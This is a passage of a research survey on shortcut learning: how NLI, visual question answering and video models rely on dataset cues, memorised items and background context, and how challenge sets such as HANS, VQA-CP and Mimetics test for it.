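Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat it as the one exception, but they tested it on only 400 items per task and could not correct for its preferred answer. The scoring may explain some of Grok's apparent difference, because Mistral Large 3, the only other model without that correction, has the next smallest gap, at 36% and 23%.

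The contrast appears in such different models that it suggests a difference between the datasets. It does not yet show that cues are responsible, because ANLI differs from MNLI in other ways too. Without numbers in the input, the open-weight models kept 96% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. ANLI pairs evidently depend on specific facts more often, and nouns express many of those facts.

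Removing adverbs had the opposite effect. The same models kept 73% to 77% on MNLI and 82% to 84% on ANLI. Adverbs include cues such as "not" and "never", but a model that read the hypothesis correctly would also change its answer if such a word were removed. Removing nouns is the better test of reliance on cues because it leaves the negation in place and removes most of what the sentences are about.

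### Cues or memorised test items

MNLI has been public since 2017, so language models may have seen its test items during training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first checked for this in the public training data of the OLMo models. They searched OLMo 2's data because no search index for OLMo 3 existed yet, and counted a text as found if it shared a run of 13 words with the data. They found 21% of the MNLI premises, against 72% and 71% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. If familiar text helped a model cope with missing nouns, accuracy should have fallen less on ANLI than on MNLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset were rarely found in OLMo 2's data.

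They also compared items whose premises were in the training data with items whose premises were not, across four models, four test sets and five ways of removing part of the input. Only 7 of the 80 differences were clearly distinguishable from zero, when about four would be expected by chance, and the 7 went in both directions. The search for premises in the training data would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies, and it provides little evidence about models whose training data is secret.

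If the alternative explanation is right and cues in the hypothesis keep accuracy up, removing the nouns should lower accuracy less on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. This held for three of the eight language models on MNLI. Accuracy on these examples fell by 7.5 points less than on the others for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 points less for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 points less for Qwen3.8-27B. For GPT-4o, it fell by 9.2 points more. On MNLI, the evidence that cues keep accuracy up is good for some open-weight models and weak for the hosted ones.

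Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. The premises are sentences from Wikipedia articles and news pages written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, wrote most of the hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, they received MNLI's original instructions and some of its examples, and they reproduced its patterns, with a negation in 39% of the contradictions. For the cue-free style, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, and none of the contradictions contains a negation. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the pairs on which the labels agreed. This left 168 pairs in the MNLI style, 148 cue-free pairs, and 52 pairs that each combine the first and current versions of a sentence in a new Wikipedia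 article.

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the items meant to be cue-free, so the two styles differ as intended, though the second still contains some cues. Models that had only memorised MNLI should lose their advantage on both sets, while models that use its cues should keep more of it on the MNLI-style items. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each system kept without nouns.

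| System | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |
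| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |

All eight language models kept more in the MNLI style than in the cue-free style, and about as much as on MNLI itself or more. Memorised test items cannot explain this. Within the MNLI-style set, the models lost 11 to 28 points less on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others, and the difference was clear for seven of the eight models, including the hosted ones. The order reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, which removed the negations. The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% in the MNLI style and 62% to 74% in the cue-free style.

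The agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because all of them were tested on the same few hundred items. Most items had a single annotator, no annotator was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer than the others. The difference between the styles is only four points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The new items also show that the cues explain only part of the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. Every model that answers directly kept 37% to 57% on the cue-free items, well above its figure for ANLI. If ANLI were fragile only because it lacks cues, the two figures would be about the same. OLMo 3 32B has a gap of 51 points between MNLI and ANLI but only 18 between the two new styles. Some of what the models kept on the cue-free items may come from proper inference from the remaining words. For example, even without nouns, "slept"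 in a premise contradicts "stayed awake" in a hypothesis.

When given the full input, the models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free items, so they can draw fairly easy inferences without the usual cues. It is unclear where the language models learned these cues. RoBERTa learned them from MNLI's training set, but the language models were not fine-tuned on it. Their training data may have included MNLI's training examples from the web, or other text in which people contradict a sentence by negating it.

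### When the model already knows the answer

Robustness to missing input can also come from general knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis show this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions paired with passages containing the evidence. They left 1,519 yes/no questions intact and removed either words from the passages or the entire passages. A classifier trained on the questions alone scored 64.5%, no better than the 64.9% from always giving the most common answer, so the questions seem to contain few cues to the answers.

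Because the models tended to answer "yes" when evidence was missing, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how often a model gave a higher "yes" score to a question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. By this measure, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on BioASQ with no passage. The same five kept 26% to 51% on MNLI with no premise. Restricting the BioASQ passages to nouns and verbs lowered performance very little, whereas on MNLI it was one of the most damaging changes. The models kept about as much performance on newer short-answer questions, some of which postdate their training data, as on older ones, so they probably already knew the biomedical facts.

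General knowledge may help on ANLI too. With the premise removed, six language models kept on average about 28% of their above-chance accuracy on both MNLI and ANLI, although a simple hypothesis-only classifier does much better on MNLI (54.3%) than on ANLI (42% to 43%). Many ANLI hypotheses concern subjects with Wikipedia articles, and general knowledge may let a model classify such a claim correctly without the premise. Removing the nouns also removes the names, which could be another reason, unrelated to how the hypotheses are phrased, why that change lowers accuracy so much more on ANLI.

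### Questions without images

*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* by Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), an early study of trained models, gave them only the beginning of each question and compared their answers to the same question across different images. The models often settled on an answer after half the question, and often kept the same answer when the image changed. They had learned the task from VQA v1, so cues in that dataset probably explain these results. Current vision-language models are trained on much of the web, which makes their answers without an image harder to explain.

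Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, measured how well such models do on 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks. They gave five models from different companies only the text and collected eight answers to each question from each model. Average accuracy was highest on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, at 66.7%. On MMMU, the collection of specialist questions, it was 51.2%. They discarded every question for which more than half of the five models' combined answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the total.

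They attribute these results partly to questions whose wording or answer options leave only one plausible answer, and partly to world knowledge, but they do not measure the two separately. For MMMU, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on the questions and its score did not rise, which suggests that knowledge or memorised items account for most of the 51.2%. No such comparison is available here for AI2D, but someone with a school education may well be able to answer a question about a food chain or the phases of the moon without the diagram.

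Questions that can be answered from the text alone seem to inflate all models' scores by similar amounts. After two further filters removed questions that nearly every model gets right and questions with faulty answers, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their ranking hardly changed. It is therefore safer to use the original benchmarks to compare models than to measure how well a model understands images.

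In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) used one dataset to try to separate the sources of the accuracy that remains when part of the input is missing. The dataset has 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, a source the models had probably seen in training. Gemini wrote four multiple-choice questions about each diagram: one on recognising an element, such as the colour of a line, one on relations between elements, one on links to general knowledge, and one on conclusions from the diagram. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on 1,500 of the diagrams.

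For the recognition questions, Chi and colleagues replaced the diagram with a blank image. Knowledge should help little with these questions, since nobody knows in advance which colour a chart uses for a television channel. The models still beat the 25% expected from guessing, and Chi and colleagues estimated the effect of cues in the wording and the options at about 15%. They had already discarded questions that could be answered without the diagram, so such filtering does not catch everything. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, scored lower on the blank images than the smallest, with 3 billion.

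Chi and colleagues estimate the effect of general knowledge at about 5% and that of memorised diagrams at about 2%, but both figures come from indirect comparisons. They base the first on the models' scores of 80.6% on recognition questions and 85.7% to 87.7% on the other questions, though the other questions should be harder if a model has to read the diagram first. However, the wrong options in those questions may have been easier to reject. They base the second on a slightly higher average score on the original diagrams than on plain graphs of the same facts. Memorised diagrams would produce that difference, but so would graphs that are awkward to read.

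Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) report a very different result in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* They collected 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Three draw on the original question or on simpler questions about parts of the image, and the fourth comes from the image alone. Without the image, six open-weight models answered only 1% to 9% of the new questions correctly. They also answered only 5% to 9% of the original benchmark questions correctly, although some of those questions come from AI2D.

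Most of this disagreement with MMGist probably comes from the answer format. Singla and colleagues had another language model judge whether a free answer matched the correct one, so there were apparently no options. Without options, a model cannot eliminate implausible ones, and a random guess is nearly always wrong. A model that declines to answer because it sees no image also scores zero, even if it would rely on the wording of the same question when given the image. The low scores show that the full answer can rarely be worked out from the text alone, but they are weaker evidence of how the models behave when they have the image. Singla and colleagues did not run this test on the commercial models, which have more general knowledge, because of the cost.

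When the images were included, all eleven models still did worse on the new questions than on the originals, and worst on those written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, Qwen3.5-9B from 69.3% to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. The images were the same throughout, so the change in questions must have caused the drop. Singla and colleagues say the drop only suggests reliance on text, because the new questions may be harder for other reasons. They almost certainly are, since Claude rated the original questions 2.5 out of 5 for difficulty and those written from the image alone 4.07, and human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini had supplied for the latter.

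Another of their tests suggests that much of the difficulty lies in reading the image. Accuracy on the new questions built from simpler ones rose by about 18 points when the prompt also included simpler questions about the image with their correct answers. Those answers supply facts that the model would otherwise have to get from the image, so the gain does not show that it had been guessing from the text.

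### Questions without videos

In action recognition, these tests remove the motion, but crude methods of removing it also damage the video in other ways. *What Makes a Video a Video* by Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this by generating plausible motion that carries no information about the action, and by selecting the most informative frames. These precautions reduced the estimated contribution of motion to a standard video network's accuracy from 25 percentage points to 6 on UCF101, and from 15 to 9 on Kinetics. The network could therefore recognise most actions without the real motion, and much of the accuracy loss in the cruder tests had come from the other damage to the video.

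Vision-language models now answer questions about videos instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions. The benchmarks for these models allow a simpler test, in which the model gets no video. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models only the questions and answer options from three benchmarks. VideoMME covers general video understanding, and VideoMMMU and MMVU require specialist knowledge. None of these benchmarks tests action labelling. The table shows accuracy without the video for some of the models.

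| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (accepts only text) | 45.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40% to 60% of the questions from text alone, but this includes lucky guesses. If GPT-5 guessed at random whenever the text was no help, its 57.1% on MMVU would mean that it answered about 47% of the questions from the text, and its 48.2% on VideoMME would mean about 31%. These are still large shares for benchmarks that are supposed to test video understanding.

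Models can answer some of the questions without the video, for several reasons. When asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful" from the word "decorated". When asked where a person is pouring cooking oil, it can reject the sink, the floor and the counter and choose the wok. Other questions need only knowledge, such as that a person climbing down a cliff relies on a rope, or a good guess about what a cat is likely to be doing. Knowledge was the most common source of correct answers on VideoMMMU and MMVU. The implausible options are a fault of the benchmark, but a model can exploit them without learning anything from it. Most of the accuracy that remains without the video therefore does not seem to come from shortcuts learned from a dataset, unlike the cues RoBERTa learned from MNLI.

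Memorisation may also contribute. GPT-OSS-120B cannot have memorised the videos, but its training data may have included the questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it, and there are no newly written video questions comparable to the new MNLI items.

More capable models score higher without the video. The average over the three benchmarks rose from 39.2% for the Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters to 48.1% for the one with 72 billion. On the recognition questions about diagrams, however, the 72-billion model did worse without the image than the smallest model. General knowledge would explain why videos and diagrams differ, since a larger model has learned more about cliffs and ropes but no more about the colours in a particular chart.

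VideoMME filtered out questions that a leading model could answer without the video, and reported a text-only score below 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues measured 41.4% for the same model. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the lower result probably reflects the filter itself or a model that often declined to answer. A low text-only score is convincing evidence that the questions require the video only if the model attempted to answer them.

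Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of frames, which gives a little evidence about the role of motion. The Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters scored between 12 and 19 points higher on the three benchmarks with 16 frames than with no video. Going from 16 frames to 64 added only 2 to 4 points. Sixteen frames spread over a long video preserve little of its movement, so most of the model's gain from the videos probably came from the appearance of people, objects and places. Showing it the same frames in random order would test this more directly.

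## Test sets on which the usual cue gives the wrong answer

A challenge set keeps the same task and the complete input, but uses examples found or made so that a known cue points to the wrong answer. A model that relies on the cue does badly on these examples, while one that does the task should score about as well as on the original test set.

A model may score poorly on these test sets because it follows the cue, or because the new examples are harder than the old ones or look unfamiliar. Its wrong answers help to separate these causes. A model that follows the cue should keep giving the answer the cue suggests, while one that can't handle unfamiliar input should make many kinds of mistake. A high score is evidence only about the cue that the test reverses, since the model may still follow others.

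### Inference pairs that share their words

Some cues in natural language inference depend on both sentences, such as whether the hypothesis uses only words from its premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set for cues of this kind. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it consists of the same words. They suspected that models trained on MNLI follow three simple rules, which they call heuristics:

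| Heuristic | What it takes a premise to entail | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

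The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. All three work well on MNLI. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right on 89% of the pairs it applies to. For the constituent heuristic, the counts are 1,004 and 58. The 261 exceptions to lexical overlap are less than 0.1% of the training pairs, so getting them wrong hardly affects the loss. About half of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule for those and keep the heuristic for everything else.

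The challenge set is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which has 30,000 pairs. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for pairs where it gives the right answer and five for pairs where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. One template produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was odd, as it could with "The book read the student". They also avoided verbs that are rare in MNLI. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model's answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

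McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN uses a parse tree, and BERT was pretrained on a large amount of other text. The table gives their accuracy on MNLI and on the six parts of HANS.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
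|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" to nearly every pair in HANS. Random guessing would have scored about 50% on both entailment and non-entailment pairs, so the errors are clearly in the direction the heuristics predict. But nearly every hypothesis in HANS repeats words from its premise, so the scores alone can't distinguish reliance on word overlap from a tendency to answer "entailment" to short, artificial sentences. Testing the models on similar templates with little overlap would help distinguish the two.

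BERT was rarely right, and its accuracy varied even between similar examples. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither of its clauses. On examples like this, BERT recognised the lack of entailment 49% of the time when the hypothesis was the "if" clause ("The doctor resigned") and never when it was the main clause ("The lawyer danced"). It also scored 0% on the simplest case, in which the hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise.

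People find HANS harder than MNLI too. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the heuristics probably do not explain their mistakes.

The failures could come from the models or from their training data. Network design matters somewhat, since SPINN had the lowest MNLI score but did better than ESIM on the constituent pairs after training on the same data. For BERT, McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the data. Other research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI did little to make it use that ability. When they added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS and ESIM scored at least 99%.

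However, BERT had not necessarily learned the task. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested the model on those. One template paired premises such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with a hypothesis that follows, "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% after it. The added data still contained passive premises with hypotheses that did not follow, so BERT had probably learned to link the passive with non-entailment. Training on the full set of added pairs also helped with comparisons such as "X is not more nasty than Y", which HANS does not contain. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

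McCoy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks of the same design generalised differently because they started training from different random weights. A single BERT model's score on HANS may therefore be less typical of BERT than its score on MNLI.

### Questions with a different set of answers

Agrawal and colleagues, who had measured how well a question's opening words predict its answer, built VQA-CP ("changing priors") to reverse that cue between training and test. They made one version from VQA v1 and another from VQA v2 by sorting the existing questions and photographs into new training and test sets.

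VQA-CP v1 combines the training and validation examples of VQA v1 and splits them differently. The examples are grouped by the question's opening words and the answer, so questions that begin "What color is the" form one group if the answer is "white" and another if it is "black". Each group goes entirely into the new training set or the new test set. In VQA v1, "tennis" is the most common answer to "what sport" questions in both the training and validation data. In VQA-CP v1, "tennis" is still the most common answer in the training set, but "skiing" is the most common in the test set.

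The procedure also tried to cover the test set's words and answers in the training set. In VQA-CP v2, the thousand most common training answers include 95.72% of the test answers. The photographs in both sets come from the same collection, so unfamiliar images or answers are unlikely to explain much of a fall in accuracy.

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model twice, once on the original split of VQA v2 and once on VQA-CP v2. All the models date from 2017 or earlier.

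| Model | All questions, VQA v2 | All questions, VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no, VQA v2 | Yes/no, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 64.42% | 19.36% |
| Network, question only | 43.01% | 15.95% | 67.95% | 35.09% |
| Network, question and image | 51.61% | 19.73% | 73.06% | 34.25% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62% | 27.47% | 73.38% | 38.94% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02% | 24.96% | 68.89% | 38.35% |
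| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 59.71% | 36.33% | 77.91% | 41.01% |

The models that use the image lost between 23 and 32 points. They scored below 50% on yes/no questions, worse than chance, which suggests that they were giving the answers that had been common in training. The best of them, Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling, lost much less on questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number, falling from 51.76% to 40.57%. The network that uses the image in a basic way lost the most. Agrawal and colleagues think the others may have held up better because they process images in more powerful ways.

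The test is severe. If most of the "yes" answers to one kind of question are in the training set and most of the "no" answers are in the test set, a model can answer most of those training questions correctly without using the picture. A model that then fails the test has learned a pattern that its training data supported. The result shows that these models used the cue when it was very strong, but not how much they would use it with ordinary training data.

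### How methods exploited the split

VQA-CP soon became the standard test for methods meant to reduce reliance on the question. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that high scores on it were often weak evidence of reduced reliance. Answers that are common in training for a given kind of question are rare in the test, and vice versa, so a method can score higher by avoiding the common training answers.

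Teney and colleagues built a method that does not use the image. It identifies the type of question from the opening words, counts how often each answer occurred with that type in training, and picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count. If 90% of the training answers for some type were "yes" and 10% "no", it would answer "no" 90% of the time. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, compared with 72.78% and 31.12% for the best published results listed in their paper. It scored 0.02% on all other questions, because there are too many possible answers to guess from.

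Blocking whichever answer a standard trained model ranked highest raised its accuracy on yes/no questions from 42.98% to 82.44%. On examples held out from the training set, where the usual cue still works, the same change lowered overall accuracy from 64.73% to 30.90%.

Researchers could exploit the reversal without intending to. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most of them used the test results to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. This favours settings and stopping points that suit the reversed answers. Most also checked that a method didn't lose accuracy in distribution by retraining it on VQA v2, which produces a different model. VQA v2 has more balanced answers, so a method that avoids common answers loses less accuracy there.

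Teney and colleagues showed this with a more ordinary method. They added copies of the training questions with random images and trained the model to give the original answer a low score on those copies. Accuracy rose from 38.82% to 55.37% at the setting that did best on the whole test, above every published result in their comparison. Nearly all the gain came from yes/no and number questions, and accuracy on the rest rose by only 0.25 points. The model lost more than ten points on held-out training examples, but it scored less than three points below the standard model after retraining on VQA v2.

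A milder setting gained about two points on "other" questions out of distribution and lost about two on them in distribution. Teney and colleagues see this as a sign of some real improvement. They recommend focusing on "other" questions, because guessing rarely succeeds there, and holding out 8,000 training examples to test the same model in distribution.

### Cues that combine words and objects

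VQA-CP reverses only the link between a question's opening words and its answer. A model could stop using that link and still answer "tennis" whenever it detects a racket. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searches for such cues in VQA v2 and uses them to build VQA-CE ("CE" for "counterexamples").

Dancette and colleagues described each training example by the words in its question, the objects that a detection program found in its image, and its answer. An algorithm then searched for combinations that often occur together and turned them into rules for predicting answers. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It matches 667 training examples and is right for 98.05% of them. They kept rules that matched about eight or more training examples and were right at least 30% of the time. This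 left about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words with objects.

They then applied the rules to the validation set. In 63,298 examples, every matching rule gives the wrong answer. In one of these, the question is "What sport field is in the background?", the picture has a racket in the foreground, and the correct answer is "soccer". In another 147,681 examples, at least one rule gives the right answer. The table shows how some models did on the two groups after ordinary training on VQA v2.

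| Model | All examples | Some rule is right | Every rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules combined into a classifier | 42.26% | 61.13% | 0.00% |
| Network, question only | 44.12% | 58.61% | 11.59% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 55.61% | 68.45% | 26.64% |
| UpDown | 63.52% | 76.69% | 33.91% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 77.65% | 32.91% |
| VilBERT | 67.77% | 80.50% | 39.24% |

All four models that use both the question and the image did far worse on the counterexamples. Because the models learned from the ordinary training set, VQA-CE avoids the objection that the cue in VQA-CP is artificially strong. But fewer of the counterexamples have "yes" or "no" as the answer, and a question that contradicts a million rules is probably unusual in other ways too, so even a model that used none of the rules would probably lose some accuracy on them.

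Dancette and colleagues looked for rules whose answers always matched a model's. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the image contains a skateboard. The rule applies to 31 validation examples and is wrong on about four. UpDown and VilBERT gave the rule's answer on all 31. The question-only network never did, so the object must have influenced the two models. This is better evidence of a shortcut than lower accuracy alone, but four counterexamples are very few, and with so many rules to search, some would match by chance.

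Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built VQA-VS, which tests nine kinds of cue separately. "VS" stands for "varying shortcuts". The cues are the question type, a keyword, an object, and various combinations of them. To choose the keyword for an example, they measured how strongly each word w in the question goes with the answer a:

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) · f(a) / K) ]

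Here f counts the examples that contain the word, the answer or both, and K is the total number of examples. The score is zero if the word and the answer occur together as often as expected by chance. The object was chosen in a similar way, so a question about the colour of a banana would probably have "banana" as its keyword.

For each kind of cue, they grouped the ordinary test examples that shared the same cue, kept the groups whose answers were unevenly distributed, and used the examples with the rarer answers as the challenge set. They did not change the training data. The table compares UpDown with LXMERT, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text.

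| Test set | UpDown | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 65.20% | 72.21% |
| Question type | 32.43% | 36.46% |
| Keyword | 45.10% | 51.95% |
| Pair of keywords | 56.06% | 64.17% |
| Question type and keyword | 55.29% | 63.22% |
| Object | 33.39% | 37.69% |
| Pair of objects | 41.31% | 46.40% |
| Question type and object | 46.45% | 53.54% |
| Keyword and object | 54.29% | 62.46% |
| Question type, keyword and object | 56.92% | 67.44% |

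Both models lost accuracy on all nine sets. Si and colleagues conclude that the models learned all nine shortcuts, but the sets do not isolate the cues. The object set contains 79% of the examples in the question-type set, which may be why the scores on the two are so similar. Rare answers are also harder to learn, whatever the cue. LXMERT did better than UpDown throughout, but its score on the question-type set was 36 points below its ordinary score, compared with 33 for UpDown.

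LMH, a method by Christopher Clark and colleagues that trains a main model alongside a bias-only model, raised UpDown's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 41.57% to 52.01%. Most of that gain did not carry over to other test sets. LMH added less than a point on the question-type set of VQA-VS, which tests nearly the same cue as VQA-CP, and lowered average accuracy over the nine VQA-VS sets by about a point. It added 0.35 points on the VQA-CE counterexamples.

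Si and colleagues also confirmed that tuning on test data can make a method look useful. The method SSL beat plain UpDown by 0.24 points when they chose the version of each model by accuracy on the challenge sets, but did 1.18 points worse than UpDown when they chose by accuracy on ordinary validation data.

### Actions without their usual setting

Mimed actions make a good challenge set for video because the action is recognisable but the usual objects and places are missing. For *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) collected 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the actions in Kinetics, keeping only those in which a human observer could recognise the action. Some of the people are mime artists, and others are playing party games or joking with friends.

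A video network that scored 74.5% on Kinetics scored 8.6% on these clips of mimed actions. Some of its wrong predictions matched the setting. When football players celebrated a goal by pretending to bowl, it predicted "shooting goal (soccer)". When someone mimed playing the piano on a covered table, it predicted "massaging back", apparently because the table looked like a massage table. In most of the clips, however, the usual cue is missing and does not point to a particular wrong answer, so we can't tell from the low score alone what the network relied on.

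Weinzaepfel and Rogez recorded whether each Mimetics clip contained a relevant object or setting. The video network was right on 4.5% of the 584 clips that had neither. Judging from its overall score, it was right on about 26% of the other 129, so objects and settings evidently helped. The difference was much smaller for a model that used features of people's posture, which was right on 12.7% of the clips without such context and about 22% of the others. This model scored only 32.8% on Kinetics, but its overall score of 14.2% on Mimetics was higher than the video network's.

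Other problems also lowered the scores. Mime artists exaggerate, and the video network recognised 4.9% of their actions, compared with 9.8% of other people's. Kinetics also has separate classes for eating different foods, which are hard to tell apart when there is no food. Training the posture model on only the 50 mimed actions, instead of all 400 in Kinetics, raised its score from 14.2% to 25.1%. It still got most of the clips wrong, but some of the difference between 74.5% and 8.6% must come from problems unrelated to shortcuts.

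The training data offered strong cues even with the people hidden. Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained another copy of the video network on Kinetics clips in which they had covered every detected person in grey. This copy scored 65.7% on the original clips, less than nine points below the network trained with the people visible.

### People on a different background

Another approach is to cut people out of a video and place them in front of a different background. Their movements stay the same, so exaggerated miming can't explain a fall in accuracy. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Haoxin Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) built two such test sets from HMDB51, UCF101 and Kinetics.

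Haoxin Li and colleagues made SCUBA ("static cues in the background") by replacing the backgrounds of videos with photographs of places, computer-generated paintings or wavy stripes. A model that does not depend on the background should still recognise the action. For SCUFO, the counterpart for the foreground, they repeated one frame of a SCUBA video. This video has neither the original background nor any motion, so a model that still names the action must be using the appearance of the people and their equipment. A high score on SCUFO therefore indicates static bias, whereas a high score on SCUBA is good. But a single frame also shows posture, so not everything that SCUFO counts as bias is a mistake like linking swimsuits with swimming.

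Haoxin Li and colleagues also tested videos whose still and moving parts conflict. They pasted a motionless person from another video into every frame of HMDB51 videos with striped backgrounds. A standard video model then did 5% worse. The same model did equally badly after training to ignore backgrounds, so the training had not taught it to ignore still figures. The added figure clutters the picture and may hide part of the action, which could account for some of the drop.

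The test also depends on how precisely the people are cut out of the original video. For UCF101, Haoxin Li and colleagues used rectangular boxes around the people, and *ALBAR* (2025) points out that each box includes part of the original background. A model that relies on the background could still do well on that version of SCUBA. *ALBAR* introduces a new version with masks that follow the outline of the body, and each video in it was checked by hand.

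HAT Action Swap shows people against backgrounds that suggest a different action, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) uses it to measure how often a model names the person's action and how often it names the one the background suggests. The second figure shows whether the model is relying on the background or is just generally confused, which accuracy on SCUBA or Mimetics cannot show.

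In one test, Slow-Only, a conventional video classifier, chose from all 400 Kinetics actions. So did CLIP and SigLIP2, which match images to text and received only the middle frame of each video. A separate test offered five options: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones. This test included two sizes of InternVL3, a vision-language model that can take several frames.

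| Model | Options | Person's action | Background's action | Accuracy on Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.71% | 26.24% | 6.31% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.32% | 15.07% | 5.75% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.06% | 20.01% | 4.63% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.81% | 55.41% | 57.64% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.25% | 53.66% | 46.84% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.46% | 58.91% | 48.95% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 40.29% | 48.84% | 62.83% |
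| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 5 | 45.73% | 48.39% | 66.61% |

All the models named the background's action more often than the person's. A random guess among 400 options would name the background's action only 0.25% of the time, so editing artefacts alone cannot explain these errors. The artefacts may still make the person harder to recognise, leaving the background as the clearer evidence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that results on artificial videos may not hold for real ones.

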